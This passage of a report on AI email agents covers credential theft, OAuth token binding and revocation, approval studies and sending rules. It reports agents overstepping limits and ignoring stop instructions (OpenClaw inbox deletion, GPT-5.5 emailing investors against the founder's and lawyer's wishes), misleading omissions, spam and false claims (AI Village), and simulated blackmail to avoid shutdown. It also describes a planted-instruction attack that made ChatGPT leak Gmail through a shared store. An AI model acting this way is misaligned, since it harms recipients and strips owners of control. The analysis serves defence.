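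#### Composio, May 2026

Composio connects agents to outside services and stores the tokens for those connections. According to Composio (2026), the attacker first got into an internal AI tool that monitored connections for failures. The attacker used it to reach the systems that repair failures automatically, and from there could run code where Composio executes its customers' tools.

Composio counted 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and 12 leaked Gmail connections. With a few from other services, they made up about 0.3% of its active connections. It advises customers to check for suspicious GitHub activity during a period of roughly eight hours on 21 May. Its public updates begin less than three hours after that period ends, which suggests that it detected the attacker itself, but it doesn't explain how.

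Composio declines to say whether anyone read its customers' mail, but it says the attacker stole some employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into other internal systems. The attacker got in through "magic links", which a service emails to users instead of asking for a password, and so must have read at least those emails.

A user could have been exposed without knowing that Composio existed. Hyperagent, a company that offers AI agents, used Composio for some of its connections. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* tells users to check their Google account's permissions and remove any entry that mentions Composio. If the accountant had connected her mailbox to Hyperagent, she might not have recognised the name Composio.

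In all three cases, the confirmed access to email is small compared with the other losses, and none of the companies says how many messages the attackers read. The attackers seem to have been looking mainly for credentials to more valuable systems. A mailbox is a good place to find them, so a small number of stolen mail tokens isn't necessarily reassuring.

### The shared store behind ChatGPT

In September 2026, Check Point Research, part of a security company, published a case in which Gmail data passed from one ChatGPT account to another. The case is closer to a hijack than to credential theft, which it resembles because the attacker ended up with a stranger's email.

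ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that can't contact other users' containers. But the containers all downloaded software packages from one internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to an item in this service, and any other container could read it. The attacker could leave instructions there and later collect the results from the same place.

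The attacker could read a victim's mail only if the victim's session first received a prepared instruction to look in the shared store, for example through a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a customised version of ChatGPT, as IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* points out. In the demonstration, ChatGPT then fetched the victim's email through the connected Gmail account and left it in the store, while answering the victim's question as usual. The only visible sign was a label beside the answer, and medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

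The Gmail token never left OpenAI's systems. The attacker could get only what the victim's session had permission to fetch, and only while the session was following the planted instruction. If the victim had disconnected Gmail from ChatGPT, the attacker would have had nothing to log in with. OpenAI has since retired the shared service.

The case still shows that isolation can fail if an agent's developer blocks every connection to the internet but overlooks an internal service that lets customers' data mix.

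### A broker that makes the call

One way to keep a token from leaking through the model is never to give it to the agent. A credential broker is a separate service that stores the token and uses it on the agent's behalf. Docker's proxy adds the secret to a request the agent has already built, but a broker goes further and makes the request itself. For the accountant's agent, it might work like this.

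1. She connects her Gmail account to the broker, which stores the refresh token.
2. The model proposes a `send_email` call with a supplier's address and the text of a reply.
3. The agent software forwards the call to the broker and identifies itself with its own key.
4. The broker checks that this agent may use this tool for this mailbox.
5. The broker obtains an access token, sends the request to Gmail and receives the answer.
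6. It returns the answer to the agent software without the token.

Arcade's *Vercel ContextAI and the OAuth hoarding problem* describes a commercial broker of this kind. Arcade also gives each tool its own minimum scope, so a tool for sending email requests only `gmail.send`.

A broker would have changed the outcome of most of Okta's tests, because an agent can't type a Gmail token into a web form or include it in a screenshot if the token isn't on the machine.

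Like Docker's proxy, a broker doesn't stop a hijack. If the call in step 2 contains an attacker's address, the broker carries it out unless it also has a rule about recipients.

Someone who steals the agent's own key to the broker can also read and send mail through the broker, although the broker can still apply its rules and record the requests. Composio now lets customers restrict their keys to chosen IP addresses, which helps if the agent always runs on the same server.

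The broker can also leak the tokens. Composio was doing much of a broker's job when the attacker broke in, and one of its interfaces could return stored access tokens to customers. Composio has since hidden those tokens for everyone. A broker should probably have no function that returns tokens. Even then, an attacker who can run code inside the broker may be able to reach everything it stores.

A specialist company probably protects a small firm's tokens better than a configuration file on the accountant's desktop does, but it also holds tokens for thousands of other customers, which makes it a much more attractive target. The firm could avoid that concentration by running its own broker on a separate machine, if someone there can maintain it.

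### A token that needs a key

The other remedy, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a cryptographic key that the agent software holds, so a stolen token is useless without the key. DPoP became a standard, RFC 9449, in September 2023, according to WorkOS. The full method has five steps.

1. The agent software generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to itself and can show the public key to anyone.
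2. When it exchanges the login code for tokens, it adds a proof, which is a short statement signed with the private key. The proof includes the public key.
3. The provider checks the signature and ties the token to that public key.
4. Each time the software uses the token, it signs a new proof that names the address and time of the request.
5. The server checks that the signature comes from the matching private key, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

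The software never sends the private key, so someone who sees the token in a chat, a log file or a screenshot doesn't have the key needed for step 4. Copying an old proof won't help much, because it was made for a different request.

Binding a token to a private key works only if the key is harder to steal than the token. If the agent software saves both in one folder, malware can copy both. A developer can prevent this by generating the key in a security chip that never releases it. An attacker who controls the machine could still have the chip sign proofs, but only until they lose access.

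The same applies to companies that store many tokens. If Context.ai had tied its users' tokens to keys in separate hardware, copies of the tokens wouldn't have worked from the intruder's own computer. DPoP might have helped less at Composio, where the attacker could run code inside the system that executes tools and could perhaps have made it sign requests.

A hijack also gets past DPoP. The agent software signs whatever request the model proposes, and the proof is genuine.

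### Support at Gmail and Microsoft

Google supports DPoP in its OAuth system. In Google's *DPoP Adoption Guide*, the software sends a proof when it exchanges the login code for a refresh token. Google's *Best Practices* says this protects that long-lived token, and strongly recommends DPoP for installed apps and apps that handle highly sensitive data. An email agent on the accountant's computer is both.

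Google's advice on DPoP is mainly about refresh tokens, and it isn't clear that Gmail also requires a proof with each access token. If it doesn't, a thief could use a stolen access token until it expires after an hour. In that time the thief could copy a good part of the archive or write to every client, so DPoP would shorten the theft rather than prevent it. The accountant also can't switch DPoP on herself, because the developer has to build it in.

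Microsoft doesn't appear to document DPoP for Outlook mail or Microsoft Graph. Unless a developer can confirm some other form of binding, it is safer to assume that anyone who holds a Microsoft mail token can use it.

Agents that use IMAP or SMTP face a further obstacle, because DPoP puts its proof in a web request and these protocols don't use web requests. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a way to carry such a proof in other protocols, including the login method that IMAP and SMTP use with OAuth tokens. The proposal is one engineer's draft and won't protect anyone unless mail providers adopt it.

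An app password can't work this way, because the program logs in by sending the secret itself. The accountant could use a broker to keep her app password away from the model, but anyone who copied it from the broker could open her mailbox with it.

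## Autonomous sending: what the agent may say in its owner's name

An agent can send an email its owner would never have written, even if nobody has hijacked the agent or stolen its credential. Whether such an email reaches anyone depends on the steps required between the model proposing it and the mail provider accepting it.

### Four levels of authority

The accountant can give her agent one of four levels of authority.

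1. With draft-only access, the agent writes a message and she sends it herself from her own mail program. Microsoft Graph's permissions can enforce this, but Gmail's can't.
2. With approval of each message, the agent software does the sending, but only after she has allowed that particular message.
3. With sending within fixed rules, software outside the model releases any message that meets set conditions and holds or refuses the rest.
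4. With sending at will, the software submits whatever the model proposes.

The last two levels are autonomous sending. A product's description doesn't always make clear which level the product offers. If the accountant writes "always ask me before you send" in the agent's instructions and nothing else enforces it, the agent is still sending at will, because only the model's compliance stops it from sending without asking. If the software shows her each draft and sends it after ten minutes unless she objects, that is sending within a rule, since a message can leave without anyone having read it. If she approves a plan to "answer this morning's invoice questions", she hasn't approved any of the individual emails.

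The owner's habits matter as much as the settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when a person approves everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration suggests.

### No way to take an email back

The accountant can usually restore a deleted message from the trash or move a misfiled one back, but she cannot retrieve an email once her provider has delivered it to a supplier's server. Gmail's Undo Send works only because Google holds the message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and Outlook's recall works only within the sender's own organisation. She can send a correction, but the supplier may already have acted on the first email.

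The email may also legally bind the firm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That was a small claim about a chatbot, and the law varies between countries, but a supplier who receives "we'll pay the full amount by Friday" from the accountant's address has a fairly good reason to rely on it.

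The supplier's mail server can't tell that an agent wrote the message. Receiving servers commonly run three checks on incoming mail:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the connecting server is on its list.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a signature. The sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the domain publishes.
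- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the "from" address the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in that address. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

If the firm has set these up properly, the agent's replies pass because they leave through the firm's real mail service. So would an email the accountant typed herself, one a hijacker caused the agent to send, or one a thief sent with her app password. The checks authenticate the domain and don't identify who wrote the email, so they protect suppliers from a stranger who forges the firm's address but not from the firm's own agent.

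### The AI Village's Christmas emails

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and Google Workspace accounts. On 22 December 2025, an organiser asked ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could, and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to send bulk email, but they sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you messages, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Its summary of the week was written by a Claude model and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

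One message went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding `.patch` to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It spent about six minutes entering the address, a subject and six paragraphs of praise, then clicked "send". It checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that its sent folder had grown from 58 to 59 messages. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember being so angry.

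The agents carefully checked that their emails had been sent but didn't check whether the recipients wanted them, even though the organiser had made appreciation the measure of success. Most of the emails got no reply, and the agents kept sending more. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first.

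The same project had already shown that agents can spread false information by email. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, but the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, declined to use a tool the agents were promoting. An agent then told the others that the charity's reply had "validated" the tool, and later emails claimed that Heifer was deploying it worldwide.

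The accountant's agent could make a similar mistake if it treats her sent mail as evidence. Suppose it wrongly tells a supplier that the firm has accepted a price rise. The next time the supplier asks, the agent will find that statement in her sent mail, under her name, and may repeat it with more confidence.

Willison's main objection is that the agents could email strangers without human review, not that they got facts wrong. He first thought that cutting off the agents' Workspace accounts would have been a better remedy than the organisers' instruction in the prompt. He then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could open a free webmail account elsewhere. The accountant can avoid this problem by giving her agent a few mail tools and no browser.

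### Simulated blackmail and fraud

Researchers have also tested what agents do with email in fictional companies. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

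This is real progress, but a perfect score on a well-known test doesn't prove the behaviour is gone. Anthropic found that training on scenarios very similar to the test could reduce blackmail without improving behaviour on a separate assessment. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour brought broader improvements, but Anthropic acknowledges that its audits still can't rule out catastrophic autonomous action. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models refused or hedged in every run, though some answers broke off partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a proper test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

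In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures. In one simulation, a startup founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors that $180,000 remained for them. The agent emailed all 11 investors, although the company's lawyer had told the founder not to send the notice until she approved the figure. The company's files also listed a $35,000 transfer to the founder. When an investor questioned the amount, the agent drafted a friendly reply that didn't mention the transfer.

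In another run, the same model sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and told the lawyer. Later, after the founder had told it to stop and while he was away, it warned investors by email not to rely on the notice. The warning may have been ethically motivated, but it was irreversible and would have been seriously harmful if the agent had misread the files.

These runs don't measure how often real agents do such things, since the researchers tailored the scenarios to produce failures. They do show that human approval protects an owner from the agent but doesn't protect recipients from the owner. If the founder had been required to approve every email, he could have stopped the warning, but he would have approved the false notice.

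### What reviewers miss

An honest owner who reads every message can still prevent a lot of harm. The accountant may know about something that isn't in the mailbox, such as a dispute with a supplier or the managing director's promise to call about an invoice. The case for approving every message depends on her reading them carefully, and several studies have measured how carefully people read.

The closest comparison to an email agent comes from medicine. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered AI drafts safe. Medical Economics reports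 that all but one submitted at least one reply containing an error. The sample was small, but the doctors were reading short messages about their own field.

What the approval screen shows can affect whether a reviewer catches a harmful email. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, some of which involved email. In one example, a user asks the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from supplier invoices. A hostile note gets the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to object, because the recipient and file name look fine.

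Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
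| The same facts, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The broader pattern is still plausible, and even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The volunteers also had an advantage over the accountant, because half of the requests they saw were bad, while she might see one bad draft in several hundred.

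Long runs of harmless requests seem to make people much less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

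Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval with that automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. People may also read an email to a client more closely than a line of code. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and it matches what software practitioners describe in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), where they say they become less careful over time, click through familiar requests and sometimes skip the review under time pressure.

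Review also takes time. If the accountant's agent drafts 40 replies a day and she spends 33 seconds on each, as volunteers did with the best screen, she needs about 22 minutes a day to approve them, and longer if she corrects any. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, in which researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. Suppliers also have to wait, and a question that arrives at night gets no answer until morning.

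### Asking less often

These results count against asking a person to approve everything, but they don't show that the agent should send everything by itself. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an approval gate that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. It models the reviewer's fatigue rather than observing people, and in that model each unnecessary request makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next real problem.

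*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to ask people fewer questions. Software first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. The lists depend on how easily someone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. For the accountant's agent, the software could refuse any message with a password-reset link, send a payment date to a supplier on file, and hold anything about bank details, disputes or new prices for approval.

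The accountant and her managing director might disagree about where to draw those lines. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, people who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

Programming agents can also make fewer approval requests by running commands in an isolated environment, where mistakes do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests with this method. The method doesn't work for sending email, because an email has to leave the isolated environment to be of any use.

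People do seem to scrutinise some requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Part of the gap probably reflects different tastes in how to do the work, but the gap still suggests that the accountant would pay more attention to five important messages than to 40 mostly unimportant ones.

She can also check her own reviewing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests tracking how long approvals take and how often the reviewer edits or rejects a proposal, and testing the reviewer with deliberately wrong proposals that the software blocks before they can do harm. For example, a colleague could put a draft with the wrong payment date in her queue once a week. If she approves it in two seconds, she probably didn't check it, and the software stops it from reaching the supplier. *AI Agents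 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding some deliberate friction and flagging low-quality approvals.

### What the products ask before sending

Some products are moving away from asking for approval by default. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode, the automated check from its study, instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic doesn't specify how this applies to sending email from a connected Gmail account. The check relies on another model's judgment, so it is less predictable than a fixed rule, but it did far better than the human testers in the study.

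Other products ask for approval without giving the user any context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services, and the default setting of the agent Manus. Both show only the question "Allow this action?" Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, as described earlier, could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval.

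Defaults change quickly, so the accountant should test her own setup, whether she uses ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. She can ask the agent to email a colleague who is expecting the message, then check whether it waits for her approval and shows her the full text and every recipient. Emailing herself would be a poor test because the product may exempt her own address from approval.

### Four rules outside the model

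Fixed rules work best in the software that holds the credential, where the model can't change them. They also have to cover every route the agent can use to send email. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a person denies a request, so an agent that can't use its `send_email` tool might try webmail in a browser.

An allowed-recipients rule lets the agent send only to addresses the firm has on file. The software must check the "cc" and "bcc" fields too, and it must compare full addresses, because anyone can use a supplier's name as a display name. The rule stops mail to strangers, but not mail to a supplier whose mailbox a criminal controls.

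An hourly cap limits the number of people one error can reach. It does nothing about a single bad message.

A delay before release holds each message in a queue where the accountant can cancel it. The delay helps only if she checks the queue or something alerts her to a problem. A ten-minute delay does little at three in the morning, when she is probably asleep.

Banning attachments stops the agent from sending the payroll file as an attachment, but not from pasting its contents into a message. The ban hardly limits replies to supplier questions, because the agent can write a payment date in the message itself.

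### When two programs answer each other

The hourly cap also limits mail loops, in which two automatic responders keep replying to each other. For example, the paper supplier's support system might acknowledge every email with "We have received your message. Please reply if you need anything else." The agent would politely reply that it needs nothing else, and the system would acknowledge that reply too.

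Programmers dealt with this problem long before language models. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834), which Keith Moore wrote in 2004, gives several remedies:

- A responder marks its replies with a header field, `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`.
- It doesn't answer a message in which that field has any value other than "no".
- It never answers a message with an empty return address, which mail servers use for delivery failures.
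- It doesn't send the same response to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the suggested default.

The agent software should apply the second and third remedies before it passes a message to the model, so the model never has to decide whether a person wrote it. The seven-day rule suits a holiday notice but is less useful here, because a supplier may ask two real questions in a week and a language model rarely writes the same reply twice.

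Many systems don't mark their automatic messages, and two AI agents may keep thanking each other in natural language. The accountant's developer therefore also needs to limit the agent's replies in each conversation. For example, the software could hold the agent's fourth reply until she has looked at the exchange.

### One hour with and without the rules

Suppose an accountant's email agent may send mail only to addresses on file, at most 12 messages an hour and without attachments. Each message waits in a queue for ten minutes before it is sent, and counts towards the hourly cap when it enters the queue. The accountant gets an alert when the agent reaches the cap.

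The supplier's support system doesn't mark its acknowledgements as automatic. It answers within a minute, and so does the agent.

| What happens | Emails sent at will | Emails sent under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes nine correct replies, six before 9:30 and three after 9:45 | 9 | 6, with 3 held by the cap |
| At 9:15, it confuses two suppliers and confirms a payment the firm hasn't made | 1 | 1 |
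| At 9:20, a stranger's message gets it to attach a list of what the firm pays each supplier | 1 | 0 |
| At 9:30, it starts answering the support system | 15 | 1 |
| At 9:45, it decides to ask all 180 suppliers to confirm their bank details | 180 | 0 |
| **Total** | **206** | **8** |

The recipient rule and the attachment rule would each have stopped the list. The delay slows the loop because each of the agent's replies now takes ten minutes to leave. By 9:45, nine messages have entered the queue, so the cap lets in only three of the 180 and blocks the rest. Alerted, the accountant opens the queue at 9:50 and cancels those three and the agent's next reply to the support system. If she had been in a meeting, all four would have gone out by 10:00, bringing the total sent to 12.

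A drawback of these rules is that three suppliers with ordinary questions have to wait because the agent used up its sending allowance on something else. The owner can release those replies herself.

The false payment confirmation passes every rule. It is one short email, without attachments, to a supplier on file, and it sits in the queue for ten minutes while she has no reason to look. A content check might have caught it, for instance if ordinary code compared the invoice number and supplier with the firm's payment records before releasing the email. Hossain and colleagues tested a more general check, which traces where the data in an outgoing action came from and compares the result with the user's instructions. When this check could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

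### The accountant's address or the agent's own

If the agent sends from the accountant's address, suppliers recognise the sender and the conversation stays in one place. They also assume that she wrote every word. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) says he has noticed a sharp increase in promotional emails made to look like personal notes. He infers that people are telling agents to find 500 recipients and email each one from the owner's account, a practice he calls "fundamentally dishonest".

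The firm could instead give the agent its own address, such as `supplier-desk@firm.example`. As with the separate supplier mailbox suggested earlier, the agent would have no tax returns to leak. The administrator could limit or close the account without affecting the accountant's, and anyone investigating a bad email could tell which messages came from the agent. Its messages would pass DMARC just as the accountant's do, and a supplier might still hold the firm to what the agent wrote.

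An agent's email can still be unwanted when it comes from a separate address. The message to Pike came from `claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org` and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system. Willison also criticises the sender's name, because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

An agent's email address should also be traceable to a responsible person. Fast Company reports that the philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email about his research from an agent that introduced itself as a Claude model. The person behind it, a Stanford student named Alexander Yue, took most of a month to come forward.

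For supplier questions, the separate address seems better. The firm can use a plain display name, such as "Supplier desk (automated)", and a signature with the accountant's name and phone number. A supplier who gets a strange answer about invoice 2214 can then call her before acting on it.

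## Revocation: what stops, and when

The accountant has four options if she wants to stop her agent. She can tell it to stop, which adds another message to the model's input. She can end its process, which closes the software that carries out the model's choices but may leave its credential working. She can revoke (cancel) the credential, which makes the mail provider refuse the agent's requests but doesn't reverse any damage already done. She can also undo the agent's work, for example by restoring deleted mail or correcting a false statement to a supplier.

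### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked on a small test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger, and it triggered compaction. An agent compresses its earlier material when a long session fills the model's context, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue says OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait during this step.

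Willison reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands that moved old mail to the trash. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

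Yue's four messages, like her original instruction, were text for the model, and such a message stops an agent only if the model reads it before the next tool call and complies. She had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand. The agent later apologised and promised "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but this didn't change what the software allowed it to do.

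Stopping the agent at the Mac mini worked, but it wouldn't have cancelled the credential. Software that restarts after a reboot can log in again with the same credential. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the user can't get to the machine to stop it.

Yue might have been able to revoke the agent's access from her phone, through her mail provider's website. Revocation doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it can take effect slowly, and an agent that is deleting an inbox can delete many emails in a few minutes. The owner should therefore start with whichever is quicker, ending the process or revoking the credential, and then do the other.

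### What each action cancels

The table is based on Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, Google's help for app passwords, and Microsoft's documentation for work and school accounts. Entries that say "assume" are cautious inferences from how tokens work, not statements by the provider.

| Action | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an app password | The program can't log in again. Google gives no delay. | Assume the program can't log in again. |
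| The user changes the account password | Cancels refresh and access tokens that have mail scopes. An IMAP session opened with OAuth can last until its access token expires, usually within an hour. | An agent on a company's server keeps its refresh token. |
| An administrator resets the password | Assume the same effect as when the user changes it. | Cancels that refresh token if the reset is in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre, but not if it is in the Azure portal. |
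| Remove one app's access | Its refresh token stops working. Assume up to an hour for an access token already issued. | Assume the app gets no new tokens, but can use an issued access token until it expires. |
| Revoke refresh tokens | The app can ask Google to cancel its own token. Assume up to an hour for an access token. | An administrator can cancel all of a user's refresh tokens at once. Access tokens last up to an hour by default, or about 15 minutes where Exchange receives the news early. |
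| Disable the account | Assume no new logins or tokens, and up to an hour for issued access tokens. | No new tokens. Issued access tokens last as long as in the row above. |

Google's help pages conflict on whether changing an account password revokes its app passwords. The Google Account help says it does, while the Workspace help says there is "currently" no impact. The rule may differ between the two kinds of account, or one page may be out of date. The accountant can avoid this uncertainty by deleting the agent's app password herself.

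Microsoft treats an agent on a server differently because it is a "confidential client", an app that can keep a secret and use it to identify itself. An app on the accountant's own computer usually can't do this. Changing her password cancels that app's refresh token if she logged in with the password, but the token keeps working if she logged in another way, such as with a security key.

An agent with application permissions logs in with its own credentials, not the accountant's, so disabling her account or revoking her sessions wouldn't stop it. The administrator would have to disable the app or remove the app's credentials.

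### How a program gives up its token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for cancelling a token.

1. The agent software sends the token to the provider's revocation address, with its own client credentials.
2. The provider checks those credentials and checks that it issued the token to this client.
3. The provider invalidates the token immediately, although some of its servers may learn of this later than others.
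4. If the token was a refresh token, the provider should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant. The standard recommends this but doesn't require it.
5. The provider answers with the code 200. It gives the same answer for a token that was already invalid, since the token is useless either way.

If the software gets the code 503 instead, it must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

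Step 2 means the accountant can't normally send this request herself, because her agent's developer holds the client credentials. She can withdraw her grant on the provider's website, which the standard allows for but doesn't describe. The standard's main purpose is to let an app revoke its tokens when a user logs out or uninstalls it, and it states that it isn't meant as a countermeasure against token theft.

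Apps don't always revoke a token before deleting their copy of it. Composio's *New Endpoint* (2026) warns developers that deleting a connected account removes the tokens from Composio but may leave them working at the outside service. It tells developers to revoke the tokens before deleting the account, since software that has deleted its copy of a token can no longer submit it for revocation. Composio announced the revocation function on 12 May 2026, nine days before the theft of its customers' tokens.

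Some services let Composio revoke only one of the two tokens, or neither, so Composio's response lists the tokens it revoked. If the accountant clicks "disconnect mailbox" in an agent's settings, she should therefore also check that the agent no longer appears in her email provider's list of connected apps.

IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft standard, would add a revocation request that names a user instead of a token. The provider would have to revoke all of that user's active refresh tokens, which would help an investigator who doesn't know which tokens a thief has. Like RFC 7009, the draft recommends invalidating access tokens but doesn't require it.

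### Why an access token can outlast its revocation

An access token may be self-contained or a reference. A self-contained token includes its permissions and expiry time, so the mail server can check it without contacting the service that issued it. This is fast, but the server may keep accepting the token after someone cancels the grant. With a reference token, the mail server has to check each request with the issuer, so a cancellation can take effect at the next request. Providers that use self-contained tokens often limit this problem by making the tokens expire quickly.

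Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, so an agent could keep reading mail for most of an hour after an administrator revokes its refresh token. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, states that nobody can revoke the access tokens themselves.

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) shortens the wait by letting its login service, Entra ID, notify Exchange Online. Microsoft lists five events that trigger a notice:

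- someone deletes or disables the account;
- someone changes or resets its password;
- someone turns on multifactor authentication for it;
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens;
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

When the agent next presents its access token, Exchange refuses it, even though the token hasn't expired, and sends back a "claim challenge". The agent then sends its refresh token to Entra ID to get a new access token. If an administrator has revoked the refresh token too, the user must log in again. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

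Agent software must support claim challenges to use continuous access evaluation (CAE). Otherwise, it gets ordinary one-hour tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) shows administrators how to filter the login records for CAE tokens, so the firm can check in advance which kind its agent uses.

Because Microsoft relies on events to end access, it lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours. A thief with a stolen token could therefore use it for much longer than an hour if nobody notices the theft. Removing a single app's access isn't one of the five events, so an administrator who needs to cut off the agent's access quickly should also revoke the user's sessions.

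### Do tokens survive a password change?

Under Google's rule, a password change cancels both refresh and access tokens that have mail scopes. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security article by a company that sells security for Google Workspace, warns that stolen OAuth tokens "survive password resets, don't expire, and are hard to observe," but Google's rule contradicts the claim about password resets for these tokens.

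The claim is accurate for many other tokens. Notebookcheck points out that Google's rule covers only grants with Gmail scopes, so an app connected only to Drive, Photos, contacts or the calendar keeps its access. The rule also covers a single grant that includes both Gmail and Drive. Google (2016) announced the policy for apps that used "multiple scopes that include at least one mail scope".

There are exceptions even for mail. Google exempts programs built on Apps Script, its tool for automating Google products. In 2016 it also exempted apps from its Marketplace, but the current help page mentions only Apps Script, so the Marketplace exemption may no longer apply. At Microsoft, as the table shows, an agent on a server can keep its refresh token after the user changes the password.

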